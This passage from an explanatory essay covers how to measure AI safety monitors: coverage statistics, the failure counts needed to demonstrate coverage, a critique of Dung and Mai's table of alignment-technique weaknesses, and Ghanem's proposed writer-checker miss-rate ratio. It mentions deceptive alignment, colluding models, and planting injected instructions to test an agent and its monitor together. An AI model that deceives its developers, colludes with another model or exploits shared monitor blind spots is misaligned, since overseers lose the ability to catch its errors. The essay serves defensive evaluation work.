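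A test that injected faults only into the planner would show 99% coverage. Overall coverage depends on how often each fault causes dangerous failures in service. If the planner's errors cause 80% of those failures, mud 15% and the wheel sensor 5%, overall coverage is about 95%. If the planner's errors cause 65% and the wheel sensor 20%, with mud still at 15%, it is 82%. Fault injection can't measure these shares, so they have to come from maintenance records, accident reports and operating experience.

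For a language-model agent, the tester can plant an instruction in a document that both the agent and its monitor read, and count how often both follow it. A shared error in training data is harder to inject. The tester could label some glass partitions as open floor in the shared training data and retrain both networks, but this is practical only for models that take little compute to train.

Attacking safeguards separately does not show how well they work together. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined measurements of single safeguards to estimate how often attacks would succeed against the full stack. The estimate was lower than the actual rate in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

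A monitor's coverage also says nothing about what its alarms cost. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures, each averaged over all the situations in which the system is supposed to work:

- Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- Residual hazard is how much less safe the monitored system is than one that makes no errors.
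- Availability cost is how much useful work the monitor prevents.

In the first section's example of 10,000 robot movements, the monitor caught 50 dangerous movements, missed 50 and stopped 50 harmless ones. If each collision counts as one unit of harm and each unnecessary stop as one unit of lost work, each of the three measures is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The monitor's coverage, which is safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard, is 50%.

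The measures are more informative when false alarms are dangerous. If one in ten unnecessary stops caused a collision, the monitor would prevent 50 collisions and cause five. The safety gain would fall to 0.45%, although the monitor would still catch 50% of dangerous movements. Like coverage, these measures apply only to one system under one set of operating conditions.

### How many failures are enough

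Suppose the monitor misses a share p of the system's failures. If the failures are independent of each other, the chance that it catches all of n failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A monitor that misses at least 1% of failures has at most a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of catching 300 in a row. If a tester observes 300 failures and the monitor catches them all, the result supports a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. For a system that fails once every 10,000 hours, collecting 300 failures takes 3 million hours of operation.

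| Coverage to demonstrate | Failures needed with no misses | Hours at one failure per 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 29 | 290,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 590,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 30 million |

A single miss raises the number of failures needed for 99% coverage from 299 to 473, and a second miss raises it to 628.

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work ten hours a day would produce about one dangerous failure a day, so testing for 99% coverage would take ten months. A developer who retrains the planner every month would collect only about 30 failures from each version. Even if the monitor caught all of them, that would support a claim of at most about 90% coverage.

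As with Weast's two subsystems, waiting for natural failures is no quicker than testing the whole product. With 99% coverage, the monitor misses a failure once in a million hours on average. Demonstrating that rate directly takes about 3 million hours, and so does waiting for 300 natural failures. Fault injection and difficult scenarios can produce 300 failures in days, but the result applies to the product only if those failures resemble the ones that occur in service.

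The failures must also differ from one another. Suppose the 300 failures come from 30 places in the warehouse, ten at each, and the monitor's results at the same place have a correlation of 0.5. The formula that Kohli applied to the nine judges gives the equivalent of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent failures per place, or about 55 in all. That isn't quite enough to demonstrate 95% coverage.

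The tester has to learn about the system's failures from a source other than the monitor, such as accident reports, a person who reviews a random sample, or a simulator that records the true position of every object. If a developer finds the system's mistakes only by reading the monitor's alarms, the records will leave out every mistake the monitor missed.

### Dung and Mai's table of failure conditions

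Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine in theory the shared causes of failure among techniques meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. They compare seven techniques under seven conditions that might make them fail. In one condition, which they call deceptive alignment, a model pretends during training to share its developers' goals. In others, several models collude, or a model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways. Most of the techniques are ways to train or modify a model rather than monitors, but the same method would work for a monitor and its system.

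Three of the techniques fit easily into current practice: training on people's ratings, training on another model's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that the first can fail under five of the seven conditions, and the other two under the same five plus collusion. Adding either of the other two to the first would therefore cover none of its weaknesses. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which reads or changes a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty. In their table, these two share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation.

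Some of the table's marks conflict with the paper's text. The discussion describes representation engineering as free of that last weakness, but the table and the detailed analysis do not. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker models and uses the results to train a stronger one. The table marks this technique as safe from deception and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. Counting both would give it four weaknesses instead of two, twice as many as representation engineering. Dung and Mai still recommend it as one of the two techniques with the fewest weaknesses.

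Even if the marks were consistent, they could not be used to calculate how often two techniques fail together. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so a 5% chance and a 95% chance get the same mark. Suppose deceptive alignment arises in 10% of cases, and each of two techniques fails in a fifth of those cases. Both could then fail together in anywhere from 0% to 2% of all cases, and the marks would be the same throughout that range. Techniques with different weaknesses can also fail together if the conditions they are weak against occur at the same time, for instance if a sudden jump in a model's abilities also makes it deceptive. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is most useful for choosing which combinations to test first.

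### Ghanem's ratio

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal from July 2026, would replace such marks with a measurement. It concerns software projects in which AI models write the code, defend it and test it for weaknesses. For a model that writes code and another that checks it, Ghanem defines

ratio = miss rate on the writer's own flaws / miss rate on flaws from other sources

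If the checker misses 12% of the writer's flaws and 4% of other flaws, the ratio of these miss rates is 3. A ratio of 1 indicates that the two models fail independently, and a higher ratio indicates that they tend to fail together. Ghanem asks for flaw-free code as a control, separate results for each kind of flaw, and a new measurement whenever either model changes. The test cases should stay secret and change regularly, because an attacker who knows them can prepare for them.

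Ghanem also lists six things two models may share and pairs each with a test. To check for a shared source of training data, for example, a tester could plant a harmless marker in public code and see whether both models pick it up. To check for a shared specification, a tester could plant an error in the requirements. Ghanem says that choosing another vendor removes only the shared training procedure and part of the shared model lineage. Ghanem reports no experiment, so the proposal's value depends on whether the ratio measures what it is supposed to.

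A high ratio can arise without any shared training. Suppose the checker misses 30% of hard flaws and 2% of easy ones, regardless of who wrote them. If half of the writer's flaws are hard, the checker misses 16% of the writer's flaws overall. If only a tenth of the flaws from other sources are hard, it misses 4.8% of those, and the ratio of the two miss rates is 3.3. Testers therefore have to match the two sets of flaws for difficulty, which Yang could not fully do.

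The ratio also has a ceiling, like the correlation φ. It can't exceed 2 for a checker that misses half of the flaws from other sources, but it can reach 100 for one that misses 1% of them. Like Yang's number of equivalent layers, the ratio doesn't show how many flaws the checker misses. A checker that misses 4% of the writer's flaws and 1% of the others scores 4, even though it lets through far fewer flaws than a checker that misses half of everything and scores 1. An assessor should report the miss rate on the writer's own flaws beside the ratio.

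Ghanem states the main claims as hypotheses and says what would refute them, which makes the proposal easier to test than most. But one of the criteria for refutation is too easy to meet. If the ratios for models with shared training were statistically indistinguishable from 1, Ghanem would reject the claim that such models fail together. A checker that missed 10 of 50 flaws from the writer and 5 of 50 other flaws would meet that criterion, although the measured ratio is 2. A study should count against the claim only if it is large enough to rule out a ratio that would matter in practice.

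The same ratio can be applied to a human reviewer. Ghanem expects people to share more of a model's mistakes if they see its verdict before forming their own, and cites indirect evidence for this. An organisation could test this by planting known flaws in the review queue and showing the reviewer the model's verdict first in a random half of the cases. In the other half, the reviewer would record a judgement before seeing the verdict.
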